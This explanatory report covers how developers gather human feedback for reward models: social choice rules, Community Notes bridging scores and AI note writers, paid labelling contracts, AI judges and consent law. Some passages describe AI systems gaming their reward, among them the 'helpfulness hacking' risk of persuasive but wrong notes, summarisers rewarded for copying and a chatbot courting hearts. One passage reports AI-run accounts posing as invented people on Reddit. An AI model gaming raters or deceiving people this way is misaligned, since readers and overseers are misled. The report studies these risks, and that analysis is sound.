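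To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each response a range of possible scores. They used Anthropic's comparisons, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but left out of the training data which was which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. Judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method doesn't require the raters' identities, so developers could try it on an archive of votes. It would show which responses divide people, but not who is on each side or whose view should count.

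### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly how to combine people's judgements, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Developers have no ideal rule to choose, since Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one person decide everything.

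The choice can determine the winner. In an example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options, here called P, Q and R. Four rank them PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | R, with 25 points to Q's 24 and P's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places and recount | P, by 12 votes to 11 after R drops out |
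| Ranked pairs | Accept the largest majorities first and skip any that contradict them | Q, because P's 12–11 win over Q contradicts two larger majorities |

Ranked pairs is another name for Tideman's method, which OpenAssistant used to merge its volunteers' rankings.

Conitzer and colleagues propose building the chosen rule into training, and call the result reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In the simpler version, several people rank the same responses, and their rankings are merged before the developer fits a reward model. In a more ambitious version, the reward model also gets information about each rater, so it can learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response. The developer then simulates ratings from a sample that matches the population and combines them. Young men could then supply most of the ratings without deciding most of the results,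 though the predictions for everyone else would be based on little data. Neither version would work with Reddit's public archives, which hold only vote totals.

Some rules are also harder to manipulate. Suppose three people honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. The person who gave it 3 can lower the average to 4 by giving it 0 instead. If the developer uses the median, or middle rating, the result is 6 either way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later research of this kind, including proofs that some training methods violate desirable conditions for a voting rule.

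A better rule can't help much when people want incompatible things. If half of a chatbot's users want one-line answers and half want full explanations, a medium-length answer may annoy everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and would do better to split up. Developers could train separate systems, either for groups defined in advance, such as countries, or for groups that emerge from the feedback. ComPO, which gave a model the name of the subreddit it was answering, is a mild form of this. But separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest keeping one system and having it list a few typical answers when people disagree.

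### How Community Notes scores a note

X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually citing sources. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. With a simple majority vote, the side with more raters would decide which notes appeared.

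The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous a particular rater is. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. A program finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings together, without any data on the raters' politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the raters' viewpoints nevertheless align closely with political leaning, with negative numbers on the left.

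The note term is the note's helpfulness score. It measures how much better than usual the note would do with a rater of average generosity and a viewpoint of zero, halfway between the sides. Suppose 40 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 judge two notes. The overall mean is 0.3 and all rater terms are zero.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
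|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging note | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from those on the right. Its average is high because it has four times as many raters on the left, which the viewpoint terms account for. In 2022 a note's own term had to be at least 0.40 for the note to appear, so only the bridging note would have qualified.

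The formula doesn't strictly require both sides to approve. With equal numbers of raters on each side, a note that everyone on one side liked and everyone on the other disliked would get the same note term as one that half of each side liked. The threshold keeps such notes off the site. In this example, a note term of 0.40 requires a predicted rating of 0.7 from someone in the middle, so even if everyone on one side finds the note helpful, at least 40 per cent of the other side must too.

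Another safeguard applies when only one side has rated a note. If every rater so far is on the left and finds the note helpful, it could be good or could merely appeal to the left, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times as heavy for note terms as for viewpoints. In the example, the ratings are 0.7 above the overall mean, and the total penalty is smallest when about 0.58 of this is assigned to viewpoint and only 0.12 to the note term. A note term of 0.12 is far below the threshold, so the note can't appear until people on the right also like it.

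The 2022 version scored the notes twice. After the first round it removed raters who had agreed with the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time, along with anyone who had written too many unpopular notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The agreement test used only early ratings made before a verdict was public, to keep people from copying the verdicts. Like the filters against trolls, this test would exclude some honest dissenters.

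Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 to test whether bridging selected notes with broader appeal than simpler methods did, including a rule that 84 per cent of raters must find a note helpful. Democrats found the notes selected by bridging about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points more. This narrowed the partisan gap, but nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the bridging notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

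According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still gives each rater and note a single viewpoint number, which limits the kinds of disagreement the rule can detect. A note that pleases both left and right but divides people by religion or country might look as if everyone agreed on it. In the 2022 data, adding a second viewpoint number improved the predictions only slightly, but the early volunteers were all in the United States.

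### Training note writers on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train language models that write notes. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, a name that Tong and colleagues later used for training on citations.

In their proposal, a reward model would predict how various types of rater would judge a draft. The developer would calculate the note term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. This closely resembles the simulated population that Conitzer and colleagues describe, with bridging as the rule for combining the ratings. Humans and AI systems would both write notes, but only humans would rate them and decide which appear.

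Models can predict the raters' verdicts fairly well, at least on clear cases. In *CommunityNotes*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) collected notes on about 105,000 posts and trained models to tell the helpful notes from the unhelpful ones. The best model for English had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of a category's notes that a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the researchers left out notes without a verdict, which are the great majority and include many that split raters along political lines. A reward model for bridging would need to recognise these divisive notes in particular.

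Li and colleagues identify four risks in their own proposal:

- **Helpfulness hacking.** A model might learn to write persuasive notes that look well sourced but are wrong.
- **Loss of human writers.** People might stop contributing if AI systems write most of the notes.
- **Blandness.** Notes might converge on one inoffensive style.
- **Rater overload.** AI systems might produce more notes than volunteers can judge.

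They suggest countering blandness by also rewarding notes that take a new approach. They would reduce the load on raters by reusing approved notes on similar posts and filtering out near-duplicates. They also suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note so that raters can spot its errors more easily. These arguments could make the training signal more accurate, but rewarding novelty wouldn't stop a model from finding new ways to mislead.

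There is no known published experiment with an AI writer trained this way, but some developers adjust their writers by hand. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung describes an early bot that used the AI search service Perplexity for research, and calls it mediocre. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, he later improved its performance by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

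X may be moving towards automatic training. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), the company's Keith Coleman calls the AI drafting feature "a new way to make models smarter" through continuous learning from community feedback. His remark doesn't show whether X trains a model on the ratings or only uses people's suggestions to revise each draft.

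### AI writers on the live site

X now lets outside developers submit notes written by AI systems, and labels them as AI-written. The ratings show how raters respond to these notes, but researchers had not trained the systems that wrote them on bridging scores.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one language model to search the web and X for evidence and another to decide whether a note was needed and write it. The writer published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, although only 814 posts had notes of both kinds.

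| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown under the post | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average note term | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average note term, counting only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed the AI notes less often, but they tended to be written later, because AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the penalty on large note terms has more effect when there are few ratings to outweigh it. This is a form of exposure bias. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had higher note terms, by a small but statistically significant amount.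 A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have appeared, 2.40 per cent against 1.89 per cent of the human notes, but chance could explain that difference.

Individual ratings were also higher for the AI notes, but the gap varied with the rater's politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, after allowing for differences between raters and between notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The curve fitted to all the ratings implies that people far enough to the right preferred human notes, although such curves are least reliable at the ends. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were tied in 71 per cent of comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8 per cent and the human note in 13.2 per cent.

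The R Street Institute, a policy research organisation, examined the whole site from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, of which 18.0 per cent appeared, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. The AI notes needed 304 ratings for every note that appeared, while the human notes needed 908.

The institute concludes that AI notes use volunteers' time about three times as efficiently as human notes. This is partly because AI notes succeed more often, but each one also received fewer ratings, an average of about 55 compared with 81. The two groups of notes were also on different posts. AI writers worked on posts that users had already flagged, and they couldn't submit notes defending a post as not misleading, which made up almost 18 per cent of the human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, where both groups wrote about the same posts, a smaller share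 of the AI notes appeared. They tested only one AI writer, so their result doesn't refute the institute's count, but the ratio of 304 to 908 can't be taken as a measure of how well AI systems write.

The site's data offer early evidence on two of the risks that Li and colleagues raised. Human writers did not leave during the period R Street Institute studied, and produced a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. The load on raters is a more immediate problem. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke. At the institute's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, this took about 6,900 hours. AI systems wrote 0.2 per cent of new notes in September 2025 and 12.7 per cent in March 2026. A May 2026 article in *Indicator*, which Li and Bakker cite, put the AI share at half, with only eight bots writing those notes.

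### Agreement and accuracy

High ratings from both sides show that a note has broad appeal, but not that it is true. Developers who want to use bridging scores as a reward need to know how often broad appeal and truth coincide.

There is good reason to expect some connection between agreement across political sides and accuracy. If each side misses 30 per cent of false claims, independently of the other, only 9 per cent will get past both. Political bias helps, because people look harder for mistakes in notes they dislike. But if both sides share a misconception, perhaps about nutrition or statistics, they will miss the same claims, and the figure could be as high as 30 per cent. Bridging therefore works best against partisan errors and does little to catch mistakes that both sides believe.

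Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree can also keep true notes off the site when one side rejects them. In the R Street Institute data, only 5.7 per cent of human-written notes on politics appeared, compared with 8.9 per cent of all human-written notes. Political notes may be worse, or accurate ones may fail because they help one side. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. A model trained on them could learn to avoid true statements that divide people, or to word them so gently that readers miss the correction.

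Wojcik and colleagues evaluated notes by their effect on what readers believe. In April 2022 they showed Twitter users posts with or without a note that the algorithm had scored highly. People who saw the note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate test on the site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts. The researchers call notes that change beliefs "objectively informative", but a false note would pass the same test if it persuaded people to reject a true post.

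Li and Bakker's data are more direct, though still weak, evidence. Raters can tick reasons for their judgements. On posts with both kinds of note, raters marked the note incorrect in 24.0 per cent of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6 per cent of those for human notes, a difference that chance could explain. They were much less likely to call the AI notes biased or argumentative (15.4 against 22.3 per cent) and more likely to praise their sources. AI notes drew fewer critical ratings, so raters may have called them incorrect less often overall. But their clearest advantages were in tone and sourcing, which a model could improve without getting more facts right.

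The AI notes do seem to have cited better sources than the human notes. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, gave sources in the AI notes an average of 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, and those in the human notes 3.21. But it had ratings for only 58 per cent of the links in the AI notes and 38 per cent of those in the human notes, and a note can misreport a reliable source.

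Even if agreement is a good guide to accuracy in today's notes, training could weaken the connection. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often left hearts at the end of a conversation, and an AI note writer could learn to produce whatever makes raters on both sides trust a note. Fact-checkers could test for this by judging the accuracy of notes written before and after training, without seeing their scores. They would need to include unpublished notes to find out how many accurate ones the rule had kept off the site.

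## Community feedback beside a paid pipeline on cost, agreement and control

Fact-checkers who judged notes in this way would work much like paid labellers, because someone else would choose the texts and tell them what to look for. A developer can do this with hired people but rarely with a forum. However, hired people cost money and have their own biases.

### What a contract buys

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical purchase from a labelling company. The two sides agree on instructions, often in an intricate document covering many priorities and edge cases. The company then delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer uses the early batches for calibration, expects to discard more of their data than of later batches, and hopes that the new data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. Each batch can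 contain outputs from the latest version of the model, which keeps the data on-policy. Meta went through 14 such rounds for Llama 2.

OpenAI first asked InstructGPT's labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but they had to guess too much about how people would use it. Midway through, OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output encouraged violence or gave harmful advice. A developer can also commission labels for dangerous requests, which people seldom post on forums.

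For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip maker NVIDIA collected detailed judgements on each pair of responses. They had the labelling company Scale AI show each pair to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator rated both responses on five qualities, said whether one was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call a tie because the team wanted them to look for small differences.

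The team asked for comparisons directly because, in its early experiments, comparisons derived from separate ratings were less useful for training Bradley-Terry reward models. Separate ratings can miss preferences: annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Researchers who build pairs from forum scores rely on the weaker method, since voters judge each reply separately.

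Lambert reports that labelling companies favour large customers, that developers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead, and that some companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to release the results. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public comparisons between votes and paid labels therefore rely on small datasets such as HelpSteer2, which may be worse than the best commercial data.

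### The price of 100,000 comparisons

Few prices per comparison are public. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 but doesn't give the number of comparisons. Each would cost $5 if the contract covered 100,000 comparisons, or $20 if it covered 25,000. At $20 each, 100,000 comparisons would cost $2 million.

Quality control raises the price of a usable pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues discarded 10 per cent of their tasks because the annotators disagreed too much, and about 22 per cent of the rest because the average showed no clear preference. That left roughly 70 per cent, so with three to five annotators per task, each usable pair took 4.3 to 7.1 judgements. Collecting 100,000 usable pairs would need 430,000 to 710,000 judgements, so a budget of $500,000 would allow $0.70 to $1.16 per judgement.

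Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gives an idea of the lowest prices. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reports that its tasks generally paid a few cents. At five cents each, 100,000 judgements would cost $5,000, and 430,000 to 710,000 would cost $21,500 to $35,500. But those tasks were mostly simple, and few people would carefully read two long answers for five cents.

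Training on free labels still costs money. A developer has to collect and filter the archive, train on far more pairs and perhaps buy a licence. Volunteer projects need servers and moderators, Arena needs someone to pay for running the models, and even the Instagram experiment needed paid checkers.

A large number of free labels can also replace only a small number of paid ones, which limits the saving. In the Qwen team's experiments, 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs trained a small reward model about as well as 7,000 paid ones. At $5 each, the paid pairs would cost $35,000. Replacing them with the Stack Exchange votes would save money only if licences, filtering and extra computing cost less than that. The votes may be worth more when a model trains on them before the paid set, which gave better results than the paid labels alone.

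### How often paid labellers agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI neither screened nor used for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening did not obviously make labellers more consistent. The labellers' preferences were also similar. When OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time, the models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 per cent of the time.

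For the earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues compared the labellers' choices with their own. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The researchers' agreement with each other varied with the difficulty of the comparison, from about 65 per cent on the hardest pairs, two varied summaries from the same model, to about 80 per cent on the easiest. It reached about 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparisons first.

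Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. This is close to what independent mistakes would produce. Suppose everyone, researchers included, picks the better summary with probability p. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A majority of three such people would be right about 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. The calculation treats all pairs as equally difficult, which they weren't, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was noise that repeated ratings could remove. Forum voters can usually see the current score, whereas paid labellers can choose without seeing anyone else's choices, so a hundred votes may contain much less independent evidence than a hundred paid judgements.

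*HelpSteer2-Preference* measures agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. The annotators' raw answers had a kappa of 0.489, usually considered moderate. The team then kept the three most similar answers for each task and dropped tasks where even these were too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear average preference raised it to 0.878.

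Some of that rise is automatic, because keeping only the most similar answers raises the agreement among them. The filter removed real differences of opinion along with careless answers. If two annotators thought the first response slightly better and one thought the second slightly better, the average rounded to zero and the filter dropped the pair, despite the two-to-one majority. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns little about questions that divide people.

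The 73 to 83 per cent agreement between Arena's voters and graduate students isn't directly comparable with these figures, because one model usually won the contests they judged.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong if most of them make the same mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 comparisons from Scale AI's labellers for each. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the articles. But the models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. The labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human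 summaries, by 97 per cent to 3 on Reddit and 89 to 11 on news.

Copying did have an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true to its source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying because it was quick.

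The labellers' low agreement with the researchers had been a warning sign. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time but with the labellers only about 40 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The team collected labels continuously as the model trained, so by the time it identified a poor worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's labels.

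OpenAI fixed the problem in its next summarisation project, where Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, trained every labeller, gave them regular feedback and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. A developer who finds a similar bias in a vote archive can filter or reweight the votes but can't retrain the voters.

Good management does not remove every bias. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, heavy formatting and flattery, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has too much influence. Paying people does not remove these biases, several of which also appear in Arena votes and user reactions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a small order effect, with annotators preferring the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. The later response may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models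 may have written more of the second responses. A developer can randomise the order of responses in new comparisons but cannot rerun a forum thread with the replies in a different order.

Paid data can also be no more useful than volunteers' data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite tests on a part of RewardBench where the reward model must tell a great answer from a good one. Llama 3 reward models with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60 per cent when trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer data, Anthropic's paid comparisons or NVIDIA's first HelpSteer set. With HelpSteer2, the score was above 80 per cent. The datasets differ both in which models wrote the responses and in how the organisers checked the labels, so the tests can't isolate the cause.

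### From odd jobs to expert work

The cheapest part of the paid market has shrunk. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026. The closure removed its workers from two other Amazon labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and, by Amazon's count, once had more than 500,000 workers.

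Amazon cited only a general review of its services. Mint reports that workers had been moving to rival platforms. It also mentions 2023 research from Switzerland, which estimated that up to 46 per cent of workers used AI for their tasks. A developer who hires such workers may be paying human rates for feedback that an AI produced.

Demand for human judgement continues outside Mechanical Turk. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* attributes the closure to AI doing more of the basic tasks and specialised companies selling the human work that remains valuable. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories now tend to use companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, whose vetted experts can handle difficult cases. Surge's revenue was reportedly $1.2 billion in 2024, and by mid-2025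 it had reportedly contracted with more than a million labellers.

This makes ordinary votes a less obvious substitute for paid labels. They could most directly replace quick judgements by non-experts, which AI systems can now supply too. Votes are closer to expert judgements where the voters know the subject, as many do on Stack Exchange's specialist sites, but a score doesn't show which votes came from experts.

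### Labels from AI systems and programs

A developer gets AI feedback by prompting a language model to rate responses or choose between them. In the UltraFeedback dataset, a language model rated several responses to each prompt. Developers often turn these ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. An AI judge can follow written instructions, label the latest outputs of the developer's model and repeat the work whenever that model changes. It therefore gives the developer most of the control of a paid pipeline without the wait for a labelling company.

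An AI judge has its own biases and repeats them across every label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which the effect of response order was between 25 and 75 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude, while for their own annotators it was about 5 percentage points. Their best reward model, trained on human ratings and preferences, scored 94.1 on RewardBench in 2024, while GPT-4o scored 86.7 as a judge. AI judges have improved since, but even a very consistent one only predicts what people would like, and a developer needs some human judgements to check it.

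Some preference pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For exact instructions, Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the rule and once without it. The developer then trains on both poems as responses to the full instruction, with the poem written under the rule marked as preferred. The label is reliable on which poem follows the rule, but not on which poem is better.

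Forum votes face their stiffest competition here, since WorldPM's clearest gains included mathematics and code, where programs can often check the answers.

### Fewer new posts

Chatbots also compete with the forums. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall is relative to Russian- and Chinese-language programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weaker at mathematics. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the site lost more than beginners' questions.

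Old posts remain available, but they can't cover software that appeared later, and fewer visitors means fewer votes on new answers. Some new answers come from chatbots. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release, because too many looked plausible but were wrong. Moderators can't catch every such answer, and hurried voters are likely to upvote plausible errors.

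AI-written posts would make an archive more useful in one respect, since they resemble the text that a reward model has to score. But the archive doesn't record which model wrote a post, or whether a person corrected it. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping only posts from before ChatGPT, but that dataset gets older every year.

### The two pipelines by criterion

| Criterion | Paid pipeline | Community feedback |
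|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $500,000 for a small contract | No fee per vote, but filtering, computing, hosting, moderation and sometimes licences |
| Prompts | The developer's choice, including dangerous requests | Whatever members or users ask |
| Question | Written instructions, which the developer can revise | None in vote archives; volunteer projects can set one |
| Text judged | Outputs of the current model | Human posts in archives; AI outputs on Arena and in deployed systems |
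| Repeated ratings | Independent, at extra cost | Often plentiful, but forum voters see earlier votes |
| Agreement | About 73–77% in OpenAI's projects | Rarely measured; 73–83% between Arena voters and students, on easier contests |
| Biases | Length, formatting, flattery, shortcuts that save labellers time | Length, formatting, flattery, herding, exposure bias, self-selection |
| Correcting mistakes | Retrain the labellers or buy a new batch | Filter or reweight old votes; redesign a live project |
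| Supply | Depends on budget and the labelling company's schedule | Large archives, but fewer new posts on Stack Overflow |

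## Legitimacy as a matter of consent, payment and a say in the result

Even if forum votes were as good as paid labels, it might still be wrong to train on them. Arguments often mix up three questions: whether people agreed to the use, whether anyone owes them something, and whether their votes give anyone authority over how a model behaves. The answers can differ. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew what their rankings were for but were not paid. A paid labeller has a contract and a wage but little influence over the instructions.

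### Did people agree to it?

A developer could defend training on a vote archive in three steps:

1. People who joined the forum accepted terms that let others reuse their contributions.
2. Training a model is one of the uses those terms allow.
3. Anyone who objects can stop contributing or withdraw what they have contributed.

One objection to the first step is that hardly anyone reads a site's terms, and nobody can negotiate them. But some contributors also license their work for reuse. Stack Overflow's users post under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt their text, even for profit, as long as they credit the writer and share adaptations under the same licence. Dataset builders often rely on such licences instead of asking people for consent. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for AI systems that work with code, states in its documentation that the researchers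 neither notified the people whose GitHub code they collected nor asked for their consent, because they used only code with permissive licences.

The second step is harder to defend for old votes. Someone who upvoted a baking tip in 2015 can't have had reward models in mind, and Reddit's user agreement didn't explicitly mention AI training until 2024, after Stanford had released SHP. For text under an open licence, a developer can reasonably argue that open-ended permission includes uses nobody foresaw, but such licences probably don't apply to votes.

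Stack Overflow's contributors tested the third step in May 2024, after the company announced a partnership with OpenAI. According to the announcement, quoted in Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*, OpenAI would use "enhanced content and feedback from the Stack Overflow community" to improve its models and would credit the community in ChatGPT. The wording did not make clear whether "feedback" included votes.

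Some users tried to delete or rewrite their answers in protest. One, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators reversed the changes within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators regarded posts as part of a collective work and let users delete them only in exceptional cases.

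The moderators had a point, since removing a popular answer hurts the readers who rely on it. But if contributors can't withdraw their work, a developer can't treat their failure to do so as consent. Voters have even less control, because Stack Overflow locks a vote after a few minutes unless someone edits the post.

### What contributors think

An experiment on r/changemyview shows how members can react when researchers don't ask for consent. In late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there, to test whether AI could change people's minds. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and complained publicly in April 2025. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

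The complaint was about undisclosed AI-written posts, not about training on votes, and deceiving people in conversation is a more serious wrong than counting votes they cast in public. Zent and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that follows when researchers put their own goals above a community's values. They also report that r/changemyview and r/AskHistorians have published guidelines for researchers on what data they may scrape and how much privacy members expect. They argue that such guidelines in effect record consent. Guidelines that members can read and dispute are better evidence of agreement than a box ticked when joining, although they bind only researchers who choose to follow them.

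Surveys of contributors have dealt mainly with text. In 2018 Fiesler and Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users about research on tweets. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets. Most thought researchers shouldn't do so without consent, though their views depended heavily on who was doing the research and what it was about. By contrast, nearly all the respondents to OpenAssistant's survey were glad to have contributed, but they had chosen to take part and knew what the data was for. People may mind less about forum votes, because a vote reveals less than a post, but neither survey asked about votes, so this is a guess.

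### Votes as distinct from text

Copyright protects original expression, and clicking an arrow to vote involves none. A voter therefore probably has no copyright in a vote for a Creative Commons licence to cover. Voters can't demand credit under the licence as writers can for their answers. European law also protects databases, but that right belongs to whoever invested in making the database, normally the platform.

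The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identifiable person, which very probably includes a record that a particular account upvoted a particular reply. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner as well as the candidate, and a vote is similarly one person's judgement of another's work. A vote total of 55 doesn't identify any of the voters, though it may still be personal data about the person who wrote the reply.

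A company that trains on individual votes needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Instead of getting consent, it can claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against people's rights and reasonable expectations. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this basis can sometimes justify training an AI model. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that protesters invoked this right for their posts. A platform could arguably comply with a request to erase votes by deleting their link to the account and keeping the totals.

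A developer's best defence for using anonymous totals may be that they don't require consent, just as nobody needs an audience's permission to report how loudly it clapped. The comparison doesn't work for users' reactions in a chatbot, because a heart is normally linked to an account and to a conversation the user may consider private.

Privacy also conflicts with accuracy. To correct for heavy voters or missing age groups, a developer would need records that data-protection law covers.

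### Reddit's claims on behalf of its users

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of breaching Reddit's user agreement by scraping users' content to train the chatbot Claude. The claims rest partly on duties to users. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit’s Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026) reports an allegation that Anthropic exploited users' personal data without their consent.

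Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which federal law would override. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and returned the case to San Francisco Superior Court, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports. In September a judge let Reddit's main claims proceed. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) lists them as breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Reddit may also amend two weaker claims, for unjust enrichment and for trespass on its systems. The case is still pending, and no court has decided whether Anthropic is liable. (National Law Review calls the September ruling a federal one. But Berg (2026), in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, attributes it to a San Francisco judge, which fits the case's return to state court.)

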